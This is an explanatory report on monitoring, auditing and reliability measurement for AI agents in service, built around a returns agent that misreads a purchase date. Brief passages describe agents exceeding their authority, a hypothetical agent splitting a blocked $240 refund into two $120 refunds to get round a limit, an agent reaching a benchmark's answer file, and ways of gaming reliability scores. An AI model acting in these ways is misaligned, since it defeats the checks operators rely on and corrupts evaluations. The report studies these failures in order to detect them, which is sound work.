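# Quality assurance, audit trails and performance monitoring for AI agents in service

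## What there is to monitor besides uptime

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are small programs that read or change things outside the model, for example by looking up an order or issuing a payment. Quality assurance for an agent in service means checking whether, while it handles real requests, it makes the right decisions, follows its rules and still performs as well as it did at release. This work borrows from software operations and auditing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and concluded that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology were still at an early stage.

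A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the code around it, which builds the model's prompts, runs the tool calls, keeps the agent's memory and usually writes the record of what happened. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. A small edit to the harness can make an agent's decisions worse even when the model hasn't changed. Jarmak (2026) complains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that developers commonly evaluate coding agents as models and then deploy them as systems.

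A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final state. A trace is the ordered record of the steps in a run, and each step is a span. "Trace" and "span" come from ordinary software, where a trace follows a single request through a chain of services, as explained in the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting data about how software runs. An agent's trace must record more. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes it as the reconstruction of a decision path, made up of the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and permissions that led to an action.

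### What service monitoring measures

Engineers who run online services generally agree on what to monitor. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* by Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016), recommends four signals: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how close the system is to full). Companies most like to advertise availability, the share of well-formed requests that succeed. They state it in "nines", so three nines means 99.9%. Operators of agents usually add cost, which they count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Dashboards display these figures, and an alert notifies a person when one of them crosses a limit.

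This guidance also covers wrong answers. The same chapter counts a response with a success code and the wrong content as an error, and adds that only an end-to-end test can detect it. OpenTelemetry's example is a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always add black shoes to the cart when a customer asks for them. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, from the same handbook, recommends that all systems track correctness, but notes that the reliability team is usually not responsible for meeting it, since correctness tends to depend on the data in the system and not on the infrastructure.

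In conventional software, that division of labour does limited harm. If a returns form subtracts one date from another, it does so the same way for every customer, so a tester who checks the subtraction before release rarely needs to check it again. An agent, however, works out in each run how the rule applies to the case. Tests before release cover only a sample of what it will do, so somebody has to keep checking correctness after release, and it isn't obvious whose job that is.

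### One refund and four questions

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to process returns. The agent handles 10,000 runs a week and may refund up to $200 without a person's approval. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. On 20 April, a customer asks to return a $180 coat. The agent calls the order-lookup tool, which returns the purchase date as 04/03/2026. The shop writes the day first, so the customer bought the coat on 4 March, 47 days ago. The agent reads the date as 3 April, counts 17 days, refunds the $180 and sends a polite confirmation.

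Every call in this run succeeds, and no dashboard shows a problem. The refund tool accepts the $180 refund because it is under the $200 limit, the payment goes through, the reply arrives within seconds, and the run costs the usual amount.

Real systems do fail like this. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, wrote up 22 incidents from about eight weeks in the life of one personal-assistant agent system, all of them cases in which something was wrong while every automated indicator stayed green. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks to guard it. The failures stayed silent for anything from 13 hours to 60 days. In one of them a logging bug put an error page into a cache, and the model, with error text where the news should have been, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened and sent it out as a routine digest. (Hugging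 Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

People discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. Wu selected the incidents for being silent, so they don't show how common silent failures are, and the people who classified them also ran the system. Still, the finding points to a problem for the shop. Wu's system sent its output to a person who read it, but nobody reads the shop's 10,000 returns a week, and a customer with an undeserved $180 has no reason to write in. Automating the reading isn't simple either. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up study, describes an automated observer that itself produced ten recorded silent failures during development.

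The service was up for the coat refund, and a stricter uptime target would change nothing. A 99.9% target allows the shop ten failed requests in 10,000, but this refund isn't among them because it counts as a success. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, attributes this problem to how monitoring tools define success. They count a request as successful if it returns the web's standard success code within the time limit. If a faulty intermediary drops the user's message from the conversation and the model invents an answer to a question it never received, the tools will still report 100% success.

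Newer products log every prompt, response and tool call. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) argues that these products are no better than older ones at showing an operator whether the agent's current behaviour is still reliable, and that people can detect a decline only by reading the logs one by one. This seems slightly too harsh, because the logs contain much of the information needed to judge reliability, though somebody still has to make that judgement.

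The decision to refund the coat was wrong, but to see this a reviewer needs the true purchase date, which the agent got wrong. The agent's closing message is not reliable evidence that a decision was right. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the world. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The coat run passes even that check, since the refund exists. Anthropic's guide also sketches a test that checks whether a refund agent verified the customer's identity, kept the amount under a limit, processed the refund, resolved the ticket and sent a confirmation. With the limit set at the shop's $200, the coat refund could pass every check. The sketch is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a sensible list of checks can miss the one rule that mattered.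 A run like this is a defective run, meaning that a careful human reviewer with the full facts would judge it wrong or against the rules.

Rao and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms operational monitoring (whether the system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure) and functionality monitoring (whether it continues to work as intended). They also list four other kinds of monitoring, for human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. If the 30-day rule had been a legal requirement rather than the shop's own policy, the refund would also have been an issue for compliance monitoring.

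A single run can't show what the agent tends to do. The misread date may be a fluke, or the agent may read every such date with the month first. If it's a habit, someone could look for a pattern, because the error can affect only purchases from the first twelve days of a month, since a later day can't be read as a month. The habit would also lead the agent to refuse refunds that the shop owed. For example, it would read the date of a coat bought on 2 April (02/04) as 4 February and turn the customer down. That customer would probably complain, so a shop that relied on complaints would learn that the agent is too strict but not that it is also too generous. If one run in a hundred ended in a mistaken $180 refund, the shop would lose $18,000 a week.

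An agent's tendencies have to be measured as rates over many runs, partly because agents vary so much from run to run. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three demonstration applications 50 times each, half of the time with injected faults, and counted the distinct traces over 25 runs of each application. Two applications left a different trace in every one of those 25 runs, and the third left 22 distinct traces. Different traces can still lead to the same result, but a reviewer who has read one trace has seen only one of the many ways the agent handles the task, and measures of the agent's reliability have to account for that variation.

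To tell whether the agent is getting better or worse, the shop needs the same measurement at two points in time and some knowledge of what else changed in between. A rise in refunds might come from a new model version, a reworded prompt, a change in the order system's date format, or the return of presents in January. According to Anthropic, when teams don't have systematic tests, users usually report that the agent feels worse after a change, and the team can verify this only by guessing and checking. An agent can get worse even when its developers have good tools, as Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, did in 2026.

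### Observability, auditability, auditing and accountability

OpenTelemetry defines observability as the ability to understand a system by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. With it, the shop's engineer can open the trace of a slow or unusual run and find the step that caused the problem. The engineer has direct access to the system and little reason to distrust its logs.

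The finance department, an outside auditor or a court may also want to know about the coat refund. They arrive weeks later, didn't see it happen, and may not take the shop's word for it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from a similar case in *Auditable Agents*. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The questions are what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. To organise the answers, they separate three terms that people often use interchangeably.

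- Accountability is the end in view: someone can establish whether the agent kept to the rules and, if it broke them, who or what has to answer for it.
- Auditability belongs to the system itself. A system has it if it creates reliable evidence, keeps it and lets an auditor see enough of it to reach such a finding.
- Auditing is the work of piecing together from that evidence what the agent did, comparing it with the rules and settling who was responsible.

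In the shop, auditing lets a reviewer judge the $180 refund. The shop must build in auditability beforehand, because no one can recover a detail that the harness never recorded. Its main product is the audit trail, a lasting record from which someone who was not present can establish what was done, under whose authority and by which version of the agent. Accountability lets the shop assign fault, which could lie with the model that misread the date, the developer who fed it an ambiguous format, or whoever decided that the refund tool should check the amount and ignore the date.

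Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on any machine-checkable rule: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. All three are possible for the coat, depending on what the harness stored. If it stored the full result of the order lookup and the date format, an auditor will find the violation. If it stored only that a lookup took place, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the 30-day rule, however many other events the log contains. If it stored the agent's summary, "bought 3 April, eligible", the auditor will wrongly conclude that the agent complied, which is worse than having no answer.

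Good observability covers part of what an audit needs, and the same trace can serve both purposes. But Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard showing every prompt and tool name may still lack the approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against later edits. The shop should also have made the refund tool check the date itself, which would have stopped this refund if the tool had the correct date. Many returns rules can't be reduced to arithmetic, though, such as those that depend on whether a coat tore before or after delivery. Even when a tool can block actions, the shop still needs to explain the blocked ones and keep a trace of those it allows. Nian and colleagues have tested separate parts of their case for auditability, using tools they developed themselves, but have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed agent.

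### The order of the work

Jarmak describes the evaluation and operation of coding agents as a dependency chain, in which a weakness at an early step can invalidate the conclusions people draw at later steps. The same holds for the returns agent, so the work follows the order of the chain.

The shop first has to define a good decision, down to which date counts as the purchase date and who may grant an exception. It then has to record each run in enough detail to check it against that definition, and protect the record so that an outsider can tell whether anyone has altered it. After that it makes sense to grade runs, using fixed rules, other models or people. Because graders make mistakes, the shop must use a sample that people have checked carefully to estimate the true rate of defective runs from the number flagged. If it makes this estimate the same way each time, it can compare the agent's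 quality from week to week. When a comparison or a complaint reveals a problem, someone has to investigate which component caused it and report the finding to those entitled to an answer.

If the harness had thrown away the order lookups, a grader working from last month's traces would be unable to spot the coat refund, and every later figure would leave it out too. Once the shop knows about the misread date, it can add day-first dates to its tests and check earlier runs to see how many other customers the same mistake affected.

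## Defining and measuring a good decision

"The agent does its job well" is too vague to check against a record. Before a shop can count defective runs, it has to define a defective run precisely enough that two reviewers who disagree about a run can settle the matter by reading the definition. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability means little without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence from those conditions. They argue that the definition has to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, and that a new prompt, model or tool can invalidate the evidence.

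### What the definition has to cover

The first thing to check is the final state of the order and payment databases. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows whose format the shop could copy. Each task lists the changes that should happen, the side effects that must not happen, the policy that applies and what the agent has to tell the user. The forbidden side effects are easy to forget, but without them, a check for the expected refund would pass an agent that refunded the right coat and also cancelled the customer's other order.

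An agent can reach the correct final state and still break policy or mislead the customer along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for a simulated airline or shop and passes if the database ends up right. A model grader (a language model that judges runs) then read the transcripts and checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it truthfully, did what it claimed to have done, reported data as the tools had returned it, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model, contained at least one fault. When retail runs also had to pass every check, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi ahead of Mistral.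 Model graders make mistakes too, but the researchers read all 131 airline successes that the grader had marked as faulty and confirmed about 94% of them.

Counting every fault equally creates a different problem. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored perfectly on a later version of τ-bench. In 128 of 140 runs, the agent broke the protocol by writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which often made no difference to the outcome. The shop's definition needs grades of severity so that such a fault does not count as much as a refund paid to a stranger. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing test does not grade severity.

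Some returns aren't the agent's to decide, and it should hand those to a person. Pan and colleagues count a justified escalation as a success. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) says the agent should escalate when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold that depends on the cost of an error and the cost of a person's review. If the person always gets it right, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. For example, if a review costs $9 and an error costs the price of the item, the agent should escalate the return of a $180 coat when it is less than 95% sure, but a $20 scarf only when it is less than 55% sure.

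This rule depends on the agent's estimate of its own chances, which is often poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. On the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), mean confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but the actual success rate was 31%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a bound on the extra cost of such errors and concludes that improving the estimates helps more than refining the escalation rule. Until the shop has checked its agent's estimates, it should also use fixed triggers, such as a disputed cause of damage.

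Escalation also has to come early enough. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, compared escalated chats with similar chats that people had handled from the start. Escalated chats took 19% longer but service quality held up when the agent had reached a technical limit, while they took 41% longer and the quality was worse when the customer was already upset. Consulting the user does not guarantee that an agent will stay within its authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 21.6% of the runs in which they had not consulted the user before finishing, and in 14.0% of the runs in which they had.

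### A specification for the returns agent

The shop's specification might look like this. It covers one named version of the agent handling written requests about orders in the shop's own system.

| Part | What the shop writes down | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The purchase date is the payment date in the order system, which writes the day first. A request within 30 days earns one refund of the price paid, to the original payment method. A later request earns none, unless the returns manager has recorded an exception. Nothing else changes. | Share of runs with the right final state; undeserved refunds and wrongful refusals, counted separately |
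| Permitted steps | The agent verifies the customer's identity before opening the order and checks the date before paying. What it says about the policy, the order and its own actions matches the record. | Share of runs without a violation |
| Severity | Low (0.25): a slip that costs nobody money or privacy. Medium (0.5): an undeserved refund or wrongful refusal up to $200. High (1.0): another customer's data disclosed, or money sent to the wrong person. | Average weight of the worst violation in each violating run; number of high violations |
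| Escalation | The agent hands over if the refund exceeds $200, the identity check fails, the cause of damage is in dispute or the customer asks for a person. | Escalations missed; escalations that the reviewer found needless |
| Confidence | Before paying or refusing, the agent records its estimated chance, from 0 to 100%, that the decision is right. | Match between stated confidence and actual results |

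The coat refund fails on the final state. It also fails on permitted steps, a medium-severity violation, because the agent's date didn't match the order record. No escalation trigger applied. A trigger for ambiguous dates would send about a third of returns to staff, because 132 of the 365 dates in a year become a different valid date when the day and month are swapped. Giving the agent dates with the month spelled out would take less staff time.

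No specification will be complete. Cao and colleagues point out that their method can't detect breaches of the unwritten norms that experienced staff follow. Reviewers will keep meeting cases that the table doesn't settle, and their rulings should go into the next version.

### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

Once the shop has defined success, it can test agents on a set of sample returns. Suppose two agents both average an 80% success rate. Agent A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the other 20%, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task.

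Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures meant to capture what a success rate leaves out. To measure outcome consistency, an evaluator runs each task several times, computes (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Agent A therefore scores 1, and Agent B scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36.

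An older measure, pass^k, comes from τ-bench and gives the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. For a task drawn at random, agent A's pass^5 is 0.80 because it succeeds every time on the 80% of tasks it can do. Agent B's is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, because it has an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task.

Most shops would prefer agent A, because someone can find out which returns it gets wrong and send those to a person. But if the shop ran agent B five times on each request before paying anything and took the majority decision, it would decide about 94% of cases correctly, at five times the cost. Voting wouldn't help agent A, because it makes the same mistakes each time.

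Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why raising each task's observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average when there are only a handful of runs. With five runs per task, this method would put agent B's pass^5 at about 0.48. The unbiased estimate, which also goes back to τ-bench, is the number of ways to pick k successful runs divided by the number of ways to pick any k runs. Evaluators have to compute it for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall 80% success rate to the fifth power would give 0.33 for both agents and hide the difference between them.

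Outcome consistency has the same upward bias. With five runs per task, agent B would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36, so scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of runs. Figures in the paper's first version (February 2026) are not comparable with later ones at all. The original formula overestimated the spread between runs, so any task without a unanimous result scored 0, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the authors' public dashboard. The authors corrected the mistake after readers of the preprint reported it.

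### The remaining formulas

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Trajectory consistency (mix of actions) | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs |
| Trajectory consistency (order of actions) | 1 − average of (edit distance ÷ length of the longer run) over pairs of runs |
| Robustness | accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, over groups of runs with similar confidence, weighted by group size |
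| Discrimination | share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of the runs with violations |

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is 0 when they are identical. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Suppose the returns agent looks up the order, checks the policy, pays and writes to the customer, and in a second run pays before it checks the policy. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the divergence is 0 and the score for the mix is 1. The edit distance is 2 and each sequence has 4 actions, so the score for order is 0.5. The order matters a lot here because the second run paid the customer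 before checking whether the money was owed.

Neither trajectory measure would have caught the mistake with the coat, because a run that misreads the date can contain the same actions as one that reads it correctly and differ only in the values the agent works with. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated identical requests and found that agents were much more consistent in their choice and order of tools (0.87) than in the arguments they passed to them (0.69). A shop that cares about amounts and dates should compare those directly.

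Rabanser and colleagues apply the robustness ratio to tool failures, changes in data formats and reworded instructions. Another measure, resource consistency, falls as cost and running time vary more between runs of the same task.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. If an agent is right about 80% of returns and reports 80% confidence in every decision, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which returns to review. An agent that reports 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but the shop could catch every error by reviewing all decisions below 97%. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number.

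### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is the Brier score. They leave safety out because serious violations are rare and an average hides rare events. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the three dimensions and causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs. Its safety score is 0.99, and including it in the average would raise the overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. On the dashboard, 14 of the 15 agents score at least 0.90 for safety, so including it would inflate the overall scores of almost all of them.

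Keeping safety separate solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is also an average. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs. Over the shop's 10,000 weekly runs, the first agent would commit 400 harmless violations, while the second would disclose a customer's data, or do something equally bad, 100 times. Pan and colleagues also multiply probability by severity, but they warn that the harm from agents is often heavy-tailed, with many benign failures and a few catastrophic ones. Weighting the most severe violations only four times as heavily as the least severe can't reflect that. The shop should therefore set a separate limit on the number of high-severity violations.

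The weights are worth checking before reuse. In the study, a model grader scored each error from 0 to 10, with instructions to score exposure of personal data between 6 and 8. Scores above 5.5 and up to 8 count as medium and get a weight of 0.5, so exposing personal data is a medium error, a rating a shop might reasonably disagree with.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports each measure separately instead of averaging them. It calls for minimum acceptable results to be set before the test runs begin, which makes it harder to change them afterwards. This seems the better approach for a firm deciding whether to keep an agent in service. An overall score is mainly useful for comparing many agents at once.

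### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated tool failures and with altered data formats. After each run they asked the agent how confident it was.

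Accuracy rose steadily over the two years and reliability rose much less. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

- **Consistency.** Outcome consistency was modest for every model, including the newest. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- **Robustness.** Most models coped well with tool failures and changed formats. Rewording the instructions did more damage, and how much varied widely between models.
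- **Predictability.** Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models were worse.
- **Safety.** Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Some of these results are less reassuring for the returns agent than they look. The format changes included dates, but a ratio over all tasks can hide an error that affects only a few. If the agent decided 95% of returns correctly with clear dates and 93% with ambiguous ones, its robustness would still be 0.98, but the shop would have 200 more bad decisions a week. Discrimination also improved from a very low starting point on τ-bench, the benchmark closer to the shop's work. For most models on that benchmark, setting aside the runs with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than setting aside runs at random would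 have. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks. By Milletarì and Kundu's formula, the standard error on the success rate of an agent like A would be about 8 percentage points however often each task was repeated, because repeating the same tasks gives no information about tasks outside the sample. For an agent like B, with five runs per task, it would be 3.5 points. Differences of a few points between models on τ-bench therefore mean little. The paper lists other limits, including that it used a single harness for each benchmark and that setting randomness to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in use.

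In late November 2026 the dashboard still showed 15 agents, none newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so evidence on later models has to come from narrower tests. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents analytical tasks in which the right decision may be to go ahead, to divert or to stop, and requires every decision to be correct in all three attempts. An average over these three categories would have hidden two results. When the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra never got a task right in one attempt and wrong in another. But in one of the categories, 11 of 13 agents failed to get any task right in all three attempts.

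### Whether capable agents need these measures

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They are responding to the objection that agents will become reliable automatically as models improve.

The objection is stronger for outcome consistency than that reply suggests. An agent's accuracy sets a minimum for its consistency score: 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) shows this effect. The study ran a weaker and a stronger model three times each on finding the causes of software faults. The share of cases solved in some attempts but not all fell from 32–36% with the weaker model to 7–8% with the stronger one. The share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the stronger model's improvement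 in that test was in reliability.

The objection is much weaker for the other parts of the specification. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the three models that Cao and colleagues tested, yet about 27% of its successes contained a fault. At the shop's volume, an agent that is right 99% of the time produces 100 defective runs a week. Accuracy doesn't measure severity, so those runs could be clumsy messages or payments to strangers. Once accuracy is very high, the shop could reasonably stop worrying about outcome consistency, but it would still have to check permitted steps and severity.

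A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues largely accept this. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that varies its route may get around obstacles that would stop a rigid one. They therefore suggest leaving out any measures that don't suit the use. For returns, consistency matters more in the outcome than in the route. Two customers with the same case should get the same answer, but it matters little if the agent asks one of them an extra question, provided it keeps to the permitted steps.

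An agent can also be consistently wrong, as a returns agent would be if it misread every ambiguous date. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that tasks on which an agent took at most two different routes over repeated runs had accuracies of 82–87%, against 41–65% where it took four or more. Inconsistency could therefore serve as a warning sign, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. On hard tasks, however, the pattern did not hold, and of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently, 52 ended in an answer scored as wrong. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.83 of the agent with the best overall score.

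### When a measure becomes a target

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. Some scores are easy to game. An agent that refuses every refund is perfectly consistent, and one that escalates everything never pays out wrongly. The Brier score can also be gamed, though less obviously. An agent with 80% accuracy that reported 80% confidence on every task would score 0.84 without assessing any individual case. That equals the best predictability score on the dashboard, where the agent with 80.0% accuracy scores only 0.81. The comparison is rough because the dashboard averages two benchmarks, but it shows that an agent can get a respectable Brier score without being able to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

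Agents can also undermine a test without any developer intending it. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA setup, it found that the agent had access to a file containing the correct answers and that file paths revealed the benchmark's name. In many cases the agent had gone straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The team removed the answers from the file, removed the revealing paths, and blocked the common sites.

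The shop can partly protect itself by pairing measures of opposite errors. If it counts wrongful refusals alongside undeserved refunds, and needless escalations alongside missed ones, an agent that refuses or escalates everything will score badly on one measure in the pair. The shop should also report discrimination alongside the Brier score, withhold some test cases from whoever tunes the agent, and regularly replace those cases with recent returns that a person has decided.

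## What the audit trail has to record

To check a run against the shop's specification, a reviewer needs the facts the specification mentions, so the harness has to record them during the run. For the coat, the deciding fact was the purchase date as the order system returned it, but other rules depend on other facts.

### The coat refund, field by field

| Field | What the harness should record for the coat | What a reviewer can't establish without it |
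|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message, the order number and the date, 20 April | What the customer asked for, and how many days had passed |
| Versions | The model that answered, and the versions of the prompt, tool definitions and settings | Which other runs had the same fault, and whether a later fix covers it |
| Tool calls | The order lookup and the refund, with full arguments, results and times | How much the agent paid, to which card and for which order |
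| Data read | The order record exactly as returned, with "04/03/2026", and the policy text in the prompt | Whether the agent misread good data or correctly read bad data |
| Rule applied | The 30-day rule, a purchase date of 3 April and a count of 17 days | Whether the agent got the date, the arithmetic or the rule wrong |
| Approval | "Not required", because $180 is under the limit | Whether a person shares responsibility for the payment |
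| Retries | "None" | Whether an earlier attempt failed or ran into a block |
| Delegation | "None"; the agent made every call itself | Which agent made the decision, and on whose instructions |
| Final state | One refund of $180, read back from the payment system after the run | Whether the money moved, and whether it moved only once |

The harness should store the data as it arrived. If it had converted every date to a standard format before saving it, the record would have lost the ambiguity that caused the mistake. The harness should also record both the model name it requested and the one returned with the answer, because the two can differ. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database company Greptime, gives the example of a request for "gpt-4o" that is answered by "gpt-4o-2024-08-06".

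The "rule applied" row is the hardest to fill because a refund tool usually takes only an order number and an amount. The date the agent relied on appears only in the text it wrote, if anywhere. The shop could require the agent to pass the purchase date and the day count to the refund tool as arguments. The misreading would then appear in the record as a value that a few lines of code could compare with the order system.

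An empty field is ambiguous. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure of coverage can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one the harness failed to record, and they suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. For the same reason, the shop's harness should write "not required" or "none" instead of leaving a field blank.

### Five dimensions of auditability

According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor must be able to state that a certain action, in a certain context, complied with a rule or broke it, that a certain person or component was responsible, and that the evidence is protected from tampering. Each part of that statement requires its own kind of evidence, which gives them five dimensions.

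| Dimension | The auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the necessary fields in each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; number of steps, or length of time, in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent complied? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
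| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A level from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digitally signed); time needed to verify the record |

The measures come in pairs because one alone can mislead. Suppose the harness logs every tool call in the coat run, but records only the tool's name and the time. Every action appears in the record, so the first measure of action recoverability is 1. If reconstructing a call requires five fields (tool, arguments, result, time and caller), the second measure is only 0.4. Similarly, a record that covers 90% of a run's phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

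Lifecycle coverage is easy to neglect because a list of successful calls looks complete. For example, an agent might try to refund $240, be blocked by the tool because the amount is over the limit, and then make two refunds of $120. A log of successful calls would show two payments within the limit but omit the blocked attempt, which is the only evidence that the agent got around the rule.

Responsibility becomes difficult to assign when agents delegate. If the returns agent asks a second agent to assess damage from a photograph, and the log records only the second agent's calls, a reviewer can see who carried out the assessment but not who asked for it or what they asked.

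Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if its scores reach thresholds that the operator sets, but they give no guidance on where to set them. Their argument that five dimensions are enough is also informal. The framework works best as a checklist, and its most useful part for the shop is probably the result about missing fields.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule can't be decided from a run's record if any one field it requires is missing from the record of every step that could supply the required fields. The proof takes only a few lines because, by their definition, a decision requires every necessary field to appear somewhere in those steps. The result doesn't depend on the number of recorded events.

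The shop requires prior approval for refunds over $200. To check a $260 refund for a jacket against this rule, an auditor needs the amount, the approval, the times of the approval and the payment (because the approval must come first), and evidence that the approval was for this order. If the harness records 40 events per run, it stores 400,000 events a week, but without an approval field they can't show whether the agent was allowed to refund the jacket.

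Read literally, the definition also makes the rule undecidable for the $180 coat, since the approval field is missing there too. An auditor would disagree, because the amount alone shows that the coat needed no approval. The missing field therefore affects only refunds over $200, the ones the rule is for.

The shop can run this test on its whole specification before the agent handles a single return. Six of its rules are simple enough for a machine to check:

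| Rule | Facts the record must contain |
|---|---|
| The request comes within 30 days | Purchase date, request date |
| The refund equals the price paid | Price, amount refunded |
| The money goes back to the original payment method | Original method, destination of the refund |
| The identity check comes before the order lookup | Result of the check, times of both steps |
| Each purchase gets one refund | Order number of every refund |
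| Refunds over $200 have prior approval | Amount, approval, times of approval and payment |

A reviewer can decide five of the six from a record that lacks only approvals. If the record contains approvals but not tool results, the reviewer can decide only the last two, because the purchase date, the price, the payment method and the outcome of the identity check all come from tool results. If the record also lacks the tool-call arguments, the reviewer can decide none.

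Agent logs often lack fields that an audit needs. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the checker flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because those fields were missing. Shah and Kathrotia also point out that an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times. The audit trail therefore needs to record how many times the agent has acted on each approval.

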